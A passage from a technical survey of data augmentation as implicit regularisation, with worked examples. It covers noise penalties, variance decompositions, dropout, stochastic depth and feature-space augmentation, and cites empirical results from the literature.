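The squared-gradient term penalises steepness and is never negative. The curvature term is awkward, because it is negative wherever the error $f-t$ and the curvature have opposite signs. A training procedure that minimised the expanded formula directly could lower it without limit by making the network extremely curved. (The true noisy loss can't fall below zero, so this is a fault of the approximation.)

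Bishop's main result is that the curvature term drops out at the minimum. The function that minimises the squared error outputs the average target for each input, and small noise moves this minimum only by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. The error there, averaged over the targets that occur with a given input, is therefore of order $\sigma^2$, and the whole term is of order $\sigma^4$. This holds even if individual targets are noisy. The argument assumes a network that is flexible enough to represent the average target and has been trained to the minimum. Early in training, or in a network too small to fit, the average error is large and the term remains.

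For a two-class network trained with cross-entropy, the same steps leave the penalty

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla a\|^2$$

where $a$ is the score before its conversion into the probability $p$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so noise does most of its work on examples the network is unsure about.

Both penalties depend on the gradient only at the training inputs. A sufficiently flexible network can be flat in a tiny region around each example and vary arbitrarily between examples. Both penalties are then zero, but the network may still have memorised its data.

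The expansion also fails when the change is large. In the $x^2$ example with $x=t=1$, the squared-gradient term is $4\sigma^2$ and the omitted term is $3\sigma^4$. The omitted term is under 1% of the total at $\sigma=0.1$, but 75% at $\sigma=2$. Crops and flips are large changes. Shifting a photograph of a shirt with one-pixel stripes by one pixel swaps the black and white pixels, and the network's slope at the original photograph is a poor guide to its output on the shifted one. Crops and flips also do not average out to the original image, as noise does.

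### Transformations of any size

With the squared loss, one identity survives for any model and any transformation. Let $\bar f(x)$ be the average output over the views of $x$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(f(\tau_\theta(x))-t)^2\big]=\big(\bar f(x)-t\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[f(\tau_\theta(x))\big]$$

Suppose the target is 1 and a network outputs 0.9 on a photograph and 0.3 on its mirror image. The squared losses are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. The mean output of 0.6 has a squared loss of 0.16, and the variance of the two outputs adds the remaining 0.09.

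The first term of the identity is the loss of the averaged output, not the loss on the original photograph. Augmentation adds 0.24 to the original's loss of 0.01, but if the network had output 0.3 on the original and 0.9 on the mirror image, augmentation would have reduced the loss by 0.24. Although large transformations penalise variation between views, the total change from the ordinary loss can be negative.

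For a linear model the two terms depend only on the mean $m(x)$ and the covariance matrix $C(x)$ of the transformed input:

$$\big(w\cdot m(x)-t\big)^2+w^\top C(x)\,w$$

Balestriero, Misra and LeCun, in *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples*, worked out $m$ and $C$ for shifts, rotations, zooms and shears. They express a transformed image as the list of original pixels multiplied by a matrix that depends on $\theta$. Only the matrix is random, so multiplying the pixels by its average gives the average image. For random horizontal shifts, the average image is the original blurred horizontally by the distribution of the shifts. The penalty pushes the weights to ignore the directions in which views of one image differ most. With $m$ and $C$ known, a formula gives the best weights, as if training had used infinitely many views.

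Balestriero and colleagues compared this formula with ordinary least squares on a finite number of transformed copies. The table gives test accuracy for linear classifiers on MNIST, averaged over ten runs. Mild transformations include rotations of up to 5 degrees, and strong ones include rotations of up to 20 degrees.

| Transformations | Training digits | 1 copy per digit | 10 copies per digit | Exact average |
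|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 12.7% | 45.8% | 55.8% |
| Mild | 10,000 | 78.5% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| Strong | 100 | 10.4% | 24.3% | 33.4% |
| Strong | 10,000 | 47.8% | 56.3% | 57.2% |

With few digits, ten copies give a poor estimate of the penalty, but with many digits, the copies of different digits together give a better one and the advantage nearly vanishes. The strong transformations did far worse at every training set size, probably because a linear classifier can only become insensitive to a rotation by ignoring pixels that also help identify the digit.

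### Averaged features and the kernel view

A kernel classifier computes a fixed list of features $\phi(x)$ for each input and fits a linear rule to them. The kernel is the product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$, which measures how similar two inputs are. Dao, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, derive an approximation to the augmented risk of such a classifier for smooth convex losses. With $\psi(x)$ the average of the features over all views of $x$, the loss on example $i$ is about

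$$\ell\big(w\cdot\psi(x_i),t_i\big)+\tfrac12\,\ell''\,\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[w\cdot\phi(\tau_\theta(x_i))\big]$$

where $\ell''$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For the squared loss $\ell''=2$ and the formula is exact. The first part amounts to training on a new kernel, in which the similarity of two images is the average similarity over all pairs of their views. The second part penalises variation between views, and for the squared and logistic losses its strength doesn't depend on the label.

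In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two parts together came closer to the true objective than feature averaging alone. Dao and colleagues also trained a kernel classifier on averaged features, with rotations of up to 15 degrees. On MNIST it reached 97.6% accuracy, compared with 96.1% without augmentation. Ordinary augmentation reached the same 97.6% but took 220 seconds instead of 54.

For LeNet, a small convolutional network, feature averaging alone gave nearly the same model as no augmentation. By contrast with the earlier results, this suggests that the variance penalty may account for most of augmentation's effect in networks that learn their features. The layer at which the approximation is applied also matters. Averaging the views' features at a late layer kept most of the accuracy gain, and one setting kept 92% of it with 30% less computation. Applying the approximation at the input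 recovers tangent propagation, an older method that penalises the output's rate of change along small transformations. The gain could then disappear almost entirely, because of the same weakness found in Bishop's expansion.

### When the spectral account predicts harm

Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, study how the penalty $w^\top C\,w$ affects the test error of linear models. In their analysis, the effect depends on the spectrum of the data, meaning the variances of the inputs along their main directions of variation. Suppose the inputs vary independently along these directions, and an augmentation that leaves the average input unchanged adds variance $c$ along a direction where the data have variance $v$. With many examples, the learned weight along that direction is $v/(v+c)$ times the true weight.

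For Gaussian noise, $c$ is the same everywhere. For random masking, which sets each input number to zero with probability $\beta$ and scales up the rest to compensate, $c$ is proportional to $v$. The table gives the fraction of the true weight that remains.

| Variance in the data | Noise with variance 0.1 | Masking 10% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

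Noise nearly removes the weak directions in the data. This helps if the target depends on the strong directions, because a large model would otherwise use the weak ones to fit errors in the targets. Masking treats all directions alike, which Lin and colleagues call isotropising the data. This reduces variance but also removes the evidence that the strong directions matter most.

That cost depends on the number of examples. Up to constant factors, their bound on the bias from masking, as a share of the error of a model that always predicts 0, is

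$$\frac{(\psi n+p)^2}{n^2+(\psi n+p)^2},\qquad \psi=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

for $n$ examples and $p$ input numbers. With 10% masking, 1,000 examples and 100 inputs, this is about 4%. With 100 examples and 1,000 inputs it is 99%, so the model may learn almost nothing. The theory predicts similar trouble for transformations that leave the population unchanged. Chen and colleagues' proof that these reduce the variance of the learned weights applies to models with few weights, where bias matters less. Lin and colleagues suspect that the isotropising effect is specific to high-dimensional linear models, so it is a weak basis for predicting harm in deep networks.

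Bias from augmentation harms regression more than classification. If an augmentation doubles every input, the learned weights are half as large, so predictions on unaltered inputs are half what they should be, but a classifier that uses only the sign of the output makes the same decisions as before. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, noise augmentation needed careful tuning for regression, while classification was fairly insensitive to the strength of every augmentation they tried.

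When several solutions fit the data, even a vanishingly weak augmentation can change which one is learned. Suppose the only example is $x=(1,2)$ with target 5. As noise shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the weights $(1,2)$, which have the smallest sum of squares of any that fit. As masking shrinks to zero, it approaches $(2.5,1.25)$, because masking penalises each squared weight in proportion to the square of its input.

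The penalty describes training on fresh random views, and copies made once before training behave differently. In simulations with 128 input features, the error of least squares without augmentation peaked near 128 examples, where the model can just fit every example. With $k$ precomputed copies per example, the peak moved to about $128/k$ examples, as if the copies were extra data. Averaging over all views removed the peak.

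### Random features and a misspecified model

These linear results assume that the model can represent the true function. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) drops that assumption. It studies a network whose earlier layers are frozen, often at random values, and whose last layer is fitted by ridge regression. The number of features $p$ grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the transformations can be of any size, including ones that alter the target.

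Their theorem approximates the test error with a formula that doesn't depend on the random training set. The formula uses only population averages, which describe how the features vary and correlate with the target, and the mean and covariance of the transformed features. The approximation error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for a fixed ridge penalty $\lambda$, but the guarantee weakens quickly as $\lambda$ approaches zero. In the simplest case, where the transformed features average to the original features and the model can represent the true function, augmentation adds its covariance matrix to the ridge penalty. It beats plain ridge if the transformed features vary in directions that carry little information about the target, and can do worse if they vary in informative directions.

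In the simulations, one random network generated the targets and a different one supplied the model's features, so the model was misspecified, meaning that no setting of its last layer could reproduce the target function. The augmentation replaced randomly chosen inputs with noise. As its weight in the loss increased, the variance of the predictions fell, but the bias stayed roughly level over a broad range. The bias rose markedly only at strengths that Morisset and colleagues call unrealistic. Their explanation is that a misspecified model is already badly biased, so the bias added by augmentation is small in comparison.

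They found similar results on MNIST when they cut a 5×5 patch from the middle of each digit and predicted its 25 pixels from the other 759. Noise, masking and a mixture of the two all improved on plain ridge regression when data were scarce, mostly by reducing variance. This fits the sign-flip example in the previous section, where the unaugmented estimate was unbiased and any added bias was easy to see. A deep network on a real task is probably closer to the misspecified case, but its features change during training, which the theorem doesn't cover. Morisset and colleagues concede that practitioners can't yet use the formula to decide whether an augmentation will help, because it requires unknown population averages.

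### Penalising inconsistency directly

If augmentation works by penalising variation between views, one could leave the transformed images out of the loss and add the penalty by hand. Consistency regularisation, the feature penalty discussed earlier as a way around wrong labels, does this. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* compares the two approaches for linear regression with $d$ inputs and $N$ examples, when the transformation leaves the true target unchanged. Let $d_{aug}$ be the number of dimensions that the transformation disturbs and $\sigma^2$ now the variance of the errors in the targets. The expected excess errors are

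$$\frac{(d-d_{aug})\,\sigma^2}{N}\quad\text{(consistency)},\qquad\frac{(d-d_{aug}+d')\,\sigma^2}{N}\quad\text{(augmented training)}$$

where $d'$ lies between 0 and $d_{aug}$. Strict consistency removes the disturbed dimensions from the problem. With 30 inputs of which 25 are disturbed, 50 examples and $\sigma=1$, its excess error is 0.1, and that of augmented training lies between 0.1 and 0.6.

The size of $d'$ depends on the transformation. Suppose an input number has no effect on the target, and we add one transformed copy of each example to the originals. If the copy flips the number's sign, the two versions cancel, and augmented training sets the number's weight to exactly zero, as enforcing consistency would. If the copy doubles the number and the inputs are uncorrelated, the fitted weight is still 60% of what least squares would give without augmentation, and it fits only errors in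 the targets. Each doubled number adds 0.9 to $d'$, while each flipped one adds 0. Copying labels therefore enforces full invariance only when the views cancel each other.

The same paper reports that consistency also beat augmented training on CIFAR-100 with a wide residual network. But consistency requires the network to process both the original and the view at every step.

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematics Framework of Artificial Shifted Population Risk and Its Further Understanding*, find a consistency term inside ordinary augmented training. For cross-entropy,

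$$R_\tau(f)=R(f)+\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p_f(t\mid x)}{p_f(t\mid \tau_\theta(x))}\right]$$

where $p_f$ is the probability that the network gives to the target. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a photograph and 0.6 on a crop, the loss on the crop is 0.51, made up of 0.11 for the photograph and 0.41 for the drop in confidence (the parts are rounded). The extra term is the shift term of the previous section with its sign reversed. It is negative when the network is more confident on the views, so it is a penalty only on average, and not always then.

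Yang and colleagues argue that this term does harm early in training. Features change a lot between views at that stage, and the term pushes the network to give them equal weight for every class, including the features that best identify the object. They therefore give the term a smaller weight, and report lower error than standard augmentation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food-101 and ImageNet. The remedy is less novel than it looks. With weight $c$ on the extra term,

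$$R+c\,(R_\tau-R)=(1-c)\,R+c\,R_\tau$$

which is the risk from transforming only a share $c$ of the examples. Reducing $c$ early in training is a schedule that starts with more unaltered images.

### Can augmentation replace weight decay and dropout?

Bishop (1995), in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, compared several methods, including explicit penalties and training on noisy inputs, and recommended explicit penalties for most practical purposes. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for image classifiers. Networks trained with augmentation alone performed as well as or better than networks that also used weight decay and dropout. They recommended omitting both, partly because weight decay and dropout need retuning whenever the network or the dataset changes.

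Earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this on one dataset but not on another. The table gives their test accuracies for Inception networks. Weight decay was the only explicit penalty on CIFAR-10, and the last column for ImageNet also includes dropout.

| Dataset | Neither | Weight decay only | Augmentation only | Augmentation and explicit penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.75% | 86.03% | 89.31% | 89.05% |
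| ImageNet | 59.80% | 67.18% | 72.95% | 77.84% |

On CIFAR-10, weight decay made almost no difference once the images were randomly cropped. On ImageNet, using the explicit penalties along with augmentation raised accuracy by nearly five points. The comparison may overstate their benefit, because the usual training settings were developed with the penalties in use.

The theory gives no reason to expect that augmentation can replace weight decay in general. Input noise can replace ridge exactly in linear regression, but flips cannot. For a photograph $x$ and its mirror image $x'$, the flip penalty is $\tfrac14\big(w\cdot(x-x')\big)^2$, which is zero for any symmetric weights, however large. A varied mixture of transformations restricts more directions, and on a particular dataset it may restrict enough of them to make weight decay unnecessary. Balestriero and colleagues read the studies by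 Hernández-García and König as evidence that weight decay does not correspond to the more advanced augmentations. Their own formula is consistent with this, since the penalty from a rotation or a shift depends on each image.

Weight decay may also work differently in deep networks, many of which use batch normalisation to rescale the sum entering each unit to a standard size. Multiplying the weights before such a step by ten leaves the output unchanged, so shrinking those weights cannot restrict which functions the network represents. It does make later gradient steps larger relative to the weights. An augmentation that penalises variation between views doesn't have this effect, so removing weight decay without retuning the learning rate also changes the relative size of the gradient steps.

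In Morisset and colleagues' simulations, augmentation improved on ridge regression at every ridge strength from 0.01 to 1, which suggests that the explicit penalty could not replace augmentation. The RandAugment and TrivialAugment training recipes kept weight decay alongside their much stronger transformations.

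## Random transformations of hidden features

Training can also apply a random transformation partway through the network. Call the lower layers $g$ and the upper layers $u$, so that $f(x)=u(g(x))$ and the hidden features are $h=g(x)$. A training step runs each input up to the chosen layer, transforms its features at random, passes the result through the upper layers and computes the loss against the original target. The gradient step then adjusts both $g$ and $u$. The augmented risk becomes

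$$\hat R_Q(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\ell\big(u(\tau_\theta(g(x_i))),t_i\big)\Big]$$

The transformations below need only a list of numbers, so they work just as well on sound, text or sensor readings as on images.

### Gaussian noise and dropout

Gaussian feature noise adds an independent random number to each feature, $\tilde h_j=h_j+\varepsilon_j$ with $\varepsilon_j\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$. At test time we leave the noise out, and the features need no rescaling because the noise has mean zero. According to *Learning by Imagining* (2025), this method improves accuracy when the test data come from a different domain than the training data.

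Training can weaken the effect of fixed-size noise on hidden features by making the features larger. If every feature becomes ten times larger and the next layer's weights ten times smaller, the network computes the same function without noise, but the noise changes its output only a tenth as much. Batch normalisation or weight decay limits this rescaling.

Dropout multiplies each feature by a random factor instead:

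$$\tilde h_j=\frac{m_j}{1-p}\,h_j,\qquad m_j=\begin{cases}0&\text{with probability }p\\1&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of dropping a feature, though several of the works below use $p$ for the probability of keeping it. With $p=0.5$, a feature of 3 becomes 0 or 6. These average to 3, so the network can use all its features unchanged at test time. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) calls this version inverted dropout. The original version leaves out the division by $1-p$, so the feature becomes 0 or 3 in training, and we multiply the outgoing weights by $1-p$ at test time to compensate. In both versions the noise grows in proportion to the feature, so making a feature larger doesn't reduce its relative noise.

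The scaling preserves the next layer's average input, but not its average output. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −2 to a unit that outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise. With dropout at $p=0.5$, the unit receives 2, 6, −4 or 0 with equal probability, and its average output is 2. Without dropout, it receives 1 and outputs 1.

### Skipping whole layers

Stochastic depth, which Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, drops whole groups of layers. A ResNet consists of blocks, each of which computes a correction $f_\ell$ and adds it to its input. Leaving aside the activation function that follows, training with stochastic depth computes

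$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+b_\ell\,f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $b_\ell$ is 0 with probability $p_\ell$ and 1 otherwise. When $b_\ell=0$, the features pass through the block unchanged. Early blocks compute simple features on which all later blocks depend, so Huang and colleagues let the probability rise steadily with depth, $p_\ell=\frac{\ell}{L}p_L$, up to $p_L=0.5$ for the last of the $L$ blocks. A 110-layer network with 54 blocks then uses about 40 of them in an average step. At test time all blocks are active, and each correction is multiplied by $1-p_\ell$. *Intermediate Loss Regularization for CTC-based Speech Recognition* (2021) divides by $1-p_\ell$ during training instead, as inverted dropout does.

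On CIFAR-10 with the usual crops and flips, stochastic depth reduced the test error of the 110-layer network from 6.41% to 5.25%. On CIFAR-100 it reduced the error from over 27% to 24.98%. On ImageNet the error was 21.98%, slightly higher than the 21.78% at constant depth. Ordinary dropout gave practically no improvement on the same 110-layer network.

Augmentation alone probably doesn't explain these gains. Very deep networks are difficult to train because the gradient often shrinks on its way back to the early layers, and Huang and colleagues partly attribute the lower error to the shorter path during training. The shorter path also cut training time by about a quarter. The method is still used, partly for another benefit. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) finds that networks trained this way tolerate skipped layers after deployment, which saves computation.

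### No fixed distribution to imitate

For flips and crops, the training set and $p(\theta)$ determine $Q$ before training starts. When the transformations act on hidden features, every gradient step changes $g$ and therefore all the views. The augmented risk is still a fixed function of the weights as long as $p(\theta)$ stays the same, so the gradient steps are correct on average.

The argument that augmentation helps by moving Q closer to P doesn't carry over to hidden features without changes. Passing draws from P through $g$ gives a true distribution of hidden features, but only for the current weights. Kukačka and colleagues accordingly write that the notion of a true distribution "may be vague" once a transformation changes the representation. Closeness to that distribution is also not a sensible goal, because halving every feature halves the Wasserstein distance between the training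 features and the true ones, and mapping every input to the same features reduces it to zero.

People also can't check by eye whether a transformation of hidden features preserves the label. They can see when a crop has removed the cat from an image, but they can't tell by looking whether a list of 512 numbers still represents a cat after half of them are set to zero.

For some kinds of input, a statistical model can show that a transformation preserves labels, without anyone inspecting examples. Wager, Fithian and Liang (2016), in *Data Augmentation via Lévy Processes*, model a document's word counts as Poisson distributed, with rates that depend on the topic, and assume that a document's length reveals nothing about its topic. Deleting each word at random with a fixed probability then gives exactly the distribution of a shorter document from the same source. The label probabilities for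 any given list of counts are the same with and without deletion, so the augmentation adds no bias however much data there is. Hidden features, by contrast, are correlated, change during training and have no comparable model.

### The dropout penalty

In a linear model, dropout on the inputs is the random masking discussed in the previous section, and its effect is easy to derive. The masked input $\tilde x_j$ has mean $x_j$. Its variance is

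$$\mathrm{Var}[\tilde x_j]=(1-p)\frac{x_j^2}{(1-p)^2}-x_j^2=\frac{p}{1-p}\,x_j^2$$

The masks are independent, so the variances add up, and the average squared loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\tilde x-t)^2\big]=(w\cdot x-t)^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2$$

For $w=(1,1)$, $x=(3,1)$ and $p=0.5$, the penalty is $1\times(9+1)=10$. We can check this by listing the masks. The output without dropout is 4, and with dropout it is 8, 6, 2 or 0 with equal probability. The squared deviations from 4 are 16, 4, 4 and 16, which average 10.

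The penalty is a sum of squared contributions $w_jx_j$, so it favours spreading the output evenly over the features. The weights $(2/3,2)$ also give an output of 4, but each feature contributes 2, so the penalty falls to 8. Over a whole training set, dropout is equivalent to ridge regression with every feature rescaled to the same size.

The penalty shrinks the weights of uncorrelated features by the factor $1-p$, as in the previous section. If $d$ features are copies of one another, it shrinks their joint contribution only by the factor $1/(1+\frac{p}{(1-p)d})$, which is 0.99 for 100 copies at $p=0.5$. Dropout therefore does little harm when other features carry the same information as the dropped ones. *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model* (Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2024) works through both extremes.

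*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) derives an approximate penalty for dropout in logistic regression. Feature $j$ of example $i$ adds a term proportional to $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,x_{ij}^2w_j^2$, where $\pi_i$ is the predicted probability. (The paper's variance formula contains a stray factor of one half.) A feature adds no penalty for examples in which it is absent, so a rare but informative word can keep a large weight. The paper's simulation had 50 informative features, each present 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative ones that were always present. On test examples that contained informative features, dropout reached 73% accuracy, compared with 66% for a tuned ridge penalty.

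The penalty describes the average loss, but training takes noisy steps. Clara and colleagues prove that, with a fixed learning rate, gradient descent with dropout keeps fluctuating and never settles on the penalised solution, although the running average of the weights converges to it. They also study a variant that computes the gradient without noise and then masks it, which converges to ordinary least squares with no penalty.

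#### When the features are learned

If dropout acts on the last hidden layer and the output is linear, the same formula holds with $h_j(x)$ in place of $x_j$. But training can now lower the penalty by changing the features as well as the weights. At $p=0.5$, a hidden unit that contributes 4 to the output adds 16 to the penalty. Four units that compute the same feature and contribute 1 each add only 4 in total, for the same output. A wide network can therefore reduce the penalty by storing information redundantly, which a linear model on fixed inputs cannot do.

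For a network with two linear layers, Clara and colleagues cite results showing that averaging over masks penalises the nuclear norm of the combined weight matrix, which favours functions that depend on few directions of the input. With more layers and nonlinear activations, there is no exact formula. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) experimentally separate dropout's effect on the average training objective from the effect of the randomness in its individual steps, which is similar to that of small minibatches. They derive approximate penalties for both effects and report that these can replace dropout in practice.

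### Projecting dropout noise back to the input

If dropout is a form of data augmentation, for each mask there should be an altered input $x^*$ that produces the same features in a network without noise. Konda, Memisevic and colleagues (2015), in *Dropout as data augmentation*, searched for such inputs and trained on them. They ran a training image through the network with dropout and recorded the noisy features. They then took 20 gradient steps on $x^*$ to bring its noise-free features as close as possible to the recorded ones. They trained the network without noise, alternating between an epoch on the original images and an epoch on these projected images with the original labels, and recomputed the projections with the current weights each time.

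For one linear layer with at least as many inputs as outputs, some input $x^*$ usually reproduces the masked features exactly, because there are enough unknowns to satisfy all the equations. With several layers of rectified units, which output zero for negative inputs, a single $x^*$ almost never matches every layer. If $x^*$ matches one layer's masked features exactly, the next layer's unmasked features match its masked ones only if its mask drops no active unit. For a layer of 1,000 units with 15% active and a drop probability of 0.5, the chance of this is $0.5^{150}$, or about $10^{-45}$ (the paper gives $10^{-47}$). Using a separate $x^*$ for each layer avoids the problem. For a small network, though, Konda and colleagues found single inputs that matched all layers well enough.

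The table gives test errors for a network that has hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,250 units and does not use the arrangement of the pixels. The drop probability was 0.2 at the input and 0.5 in the hidden layers.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout on the input only | 1.12% | 40.9% |
| Dropout on the input and hidden layers | 0.95% | 39.0% |
| Projected inputs, no noise in the network | 0.99% | 37.9% |

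Projection did about as well as dropout. The scores differ by four of the 10,000 test digits on MNIST and by about two standard errors of a single score on CIFAR-10. So at least in this network, the benefit doesn't depend on noise in the hidden layers during weight updates. Konda and colleagues conclude that dropout's benefit may not depend on preventing co-adaptation, in which hidden units come to rely on particular other units.

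It is weaker evidence that dropout *is* augmentation. Dropout generated the projected inputs using the network's current weights, so unlike flips, they add no outside knowledge. The network also saw clean images in every other epoch, which never happens in dropout training, and the comparison includes no network trained without noise. Errors near 40% are far above the 14% that the small Inception reached without augmentation, and Konda and colleagues say that larger networks need further experiments.

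Their other test was based on the idea that if dropout is augmentation, more varied noise should give more varied examples. They drew the drop probability afresh for every example and layer, between 0 and 0.5, in networks with a different activation function. The error fell from 1.02% to 0.91% on MNIST and from 39.61% to 38.42% on CIFAR-10. But the average drop probability in the hidden layers also fell, from 0.5 to 0.25, so the more varied noise may not be what reduced the error.

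There is some evidence that dropout is not completely equivalent to data augmentation. Augmentation uses the same transformed example to compute the loss and the gradient. In *Demystifying Dropout*, Gao, Pei and Huang (2019) separated the forward pass, which computes the prediction, from the backward pass, which computes the gradient, and found that generalisation was best when the two passes had different levels of noise.

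### Noisy weights and averaged networks

The same dropout step also has a description in which the data stay fixed and the weights are random. For one unit,

$$w\cdot(m\odot h)=(w\odot m)\cdot h$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. Zeroing a feature and zeroing every weight that leaves it give the same output, so no experiment on the outputs can tell the two descriptions apart. *Regularising Deep Networks with Deep Generative Models* (2019) writes them side by side: augmentation averages predictions over random inputs, and dropout averages them over random weights. Kukačka and colleagues call the choice a matter of "taste and goals". They prefer to treat dropout as a transformation of the features and stochastic depth as a random change of architecture.

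Random weights suggest a Bayesian interpretation, in which a learner keeps many plausible models and weighs them by how well they explain the data. *A Bayesian encourages dropout* (Maeda, 2014) treats dropout as averaging over models that use different sets of features, so the drop probability can be learned from the data. In Gal and Ghahramani's later version of this interpretation, the spread of predictions under different dropout masks measures the network's uncertainty.

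Dropout can also be seen as training many networks that share weights, one for each mask. A layer of 1,000 units has $2^{1000}$ masks, and at test time the scaled network replaces the average of these networks' predictions. For a single layer that turns scores into class probabilities, this is exact, because scaling averages the scores, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the predicted probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. *Maxout Networks* (2013) adds that it is also exact for any stack of linear layers. For other networks it is an approximation, as with the unit that outputs 1 instead of 2. The paper proposes a unit that outputs the largest of several linear functions, and finds that the approximation is more accurate with this unit than with a curved activation.

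Dropout can be understood both as augmentation, which describes what it minimises, and as averaging, which explains why removing the noise at test time works. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) points out that it is unclear whether the averaging matters most or whether dropout mainly forces each unit to be useful in many contexts.

### Moving features along chosen directions

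Dropout and Gaussian noise do not depend on what the features represent. A more selective approach moves an example's features based on other examples of the same class. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Dataset Augmentation in Feature Space*, first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short list of features and reconstructs the input from it. They then trained a classifier on the compressed features, which stayed fixed in this second stage. This avoided the problem of the feature distribution shifting during training.

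For an example with features $c_j$ and a nearby example of the same class with features $c_k$, they compared three operations:

$$c_j+\gamma\varepsilon\ \text{(noise)},\qquad c_j+\lambda(c_k-c_j)\ \text{(interpolation)},\qquad c_j+\lambda(c_j-c_k)\ \text{(extrapolation)}$$

They set $\lambda=0.5$. If $c_j=(2,1)$ and $c_k=(4,1)$, interpolation gives $(3,1)$ and extrapolation gives $(1,1)$. The table shows their test errors.

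| Dataset | No feature augmentation | Noise | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken Arabic digits, 10 classes | 1.36% | 1.10% | 1.57% | 0.74% |
| Sign language, 95 classes | 1.53% | 1.67% | 1.87% | 1.21% |
| Recorded body movements, 16 classes | 4.92% | – | – | 3.59% |
| MNIST | 1.09% | – | – | 0.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.65% | – | – | 29.24% |

DeVries and Taylor suggest that noise failed on the sign-language data because, with 95 classes, it is more likely to move an example's features among those of another class. The example would then have the wrong label, the same problem discussed earlier, but people can't detect it by looking at the features.

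Interpolation probably hurt because it makes each class look narrower than it is. The midpoint of two independent examples has half the variance of a single example, while extrapolation with $\lambda=0.5$ gives 2.5 times the variance. Both effects are smaller when the examples are neighbours. On artificial data, extrapolation helped when the class boundary was complicated and hurt when it was simple, while interpolation helped in the simple cases.

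Learned features accounted for only part of the gain. On MNIST, extrapolating between raw pixels lowered the error to 1.01%, more than half of the improvement. When DeVries and Taylor decoded the extrapolated features into CIFAR-10 images and trained a stronger network on them together with the originals, the error rose from 7.33% to 8.80%. The autoencoder's reconstructions were poor, and training on them alone gave an error of 13.60%. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that experiments by Wong and colleagues also favour transforming the input over transforming features alone, where suitable input transformations exist.

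#### Sampling from a class's own variation

Later methods draw directions from the way a class varies. *Good-Enough Example Extrapolation* (2021) includes a simple version among its baselines, which adds the difference between two examples of a class to a third. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Deep Networks with Semantic Data Augmentation*, sample from the whole range of such differences. They observe that some directions in feature space correspond to meaningful changes, such as putting glasses on a person, but that the same change makes no sense for a car. They therefore compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$ of the features in each class and draw the augmented features from $N(h,\lambda\Sigma_t)$. Some people in the training set wear glasses and others don't, so that direction has a large variance for "person" and almost none for "car". *Semantic Data Augmentation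 for Long-tailed Facial Expression Recognition* (2024) also uses class covariances, because a random direction might add tears or a frown to a face labelled "happy".

The method needs no sampling in practice. For infinitely many draws, the average cross-entropy loss is at most the ordinary loss with each wrong class's score raised by

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(w_j-w_t)^\top\Sigma_t\,(w_j-w_t)$$

where $w_j$ and $w_t$ are the last-layer weights of the wrong and the right class. Suppose there are two classes, the right one leads by 3, the variance along $w_j-w_t$ is 4 and $\lambda=0.5$. The wrong score rises by 1, and the loss goes from 0.05 to 0.13. The network must therefore separate two classes by a wider margin if the right class varies a lot in the direction that separates them. The added computation is negligible, and Wang and colleagues report gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

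This method acts on features that are still changing and, unlike dropout, estimates the distribution of its random changes from them. Early in training the covariances carry little information, so $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows steadily. The covariances are also hard to estimate from few examples. A matrix for 64 features has 2,080 distinct entries, and when estimated from 30 images per class it has zero variance in at least 35 directions. *Fine-grained Recognition with Learnable Semantic Data Augmentation* (2023) raises this problem for tasks such as telling apart similar species, where images within a class differ a lot and the classes differ little. A change that is normal within one class can then move an example into another. The paper proposes training a small network to predict suitable directions for each example.

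Recent work also tries to find better feature spaces for these transformations. *Semantics-Aware Generative Latent Data Augmentation for Learning in Low-Resource Domains* (2026) generates new features in the representation space of a large pretrained network, assuming that distances there reflect differences in meaning better than pixel distances do. *Image augmentation with invertible networks in interactive satellite image change detection* (2025) uses an invertible network $f$, so every feature vector corresponds to exactly one image. It adds noise to the features, or mixes those of two examples with the same label, and recovers the image with $f^{-1}$. This avoids the reconstruction errors that degraded DeVries and Taylor's decoded images, and it lets a person check by eye whether the label still fits.

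## Evidence from image classifiers on why augmentation helps

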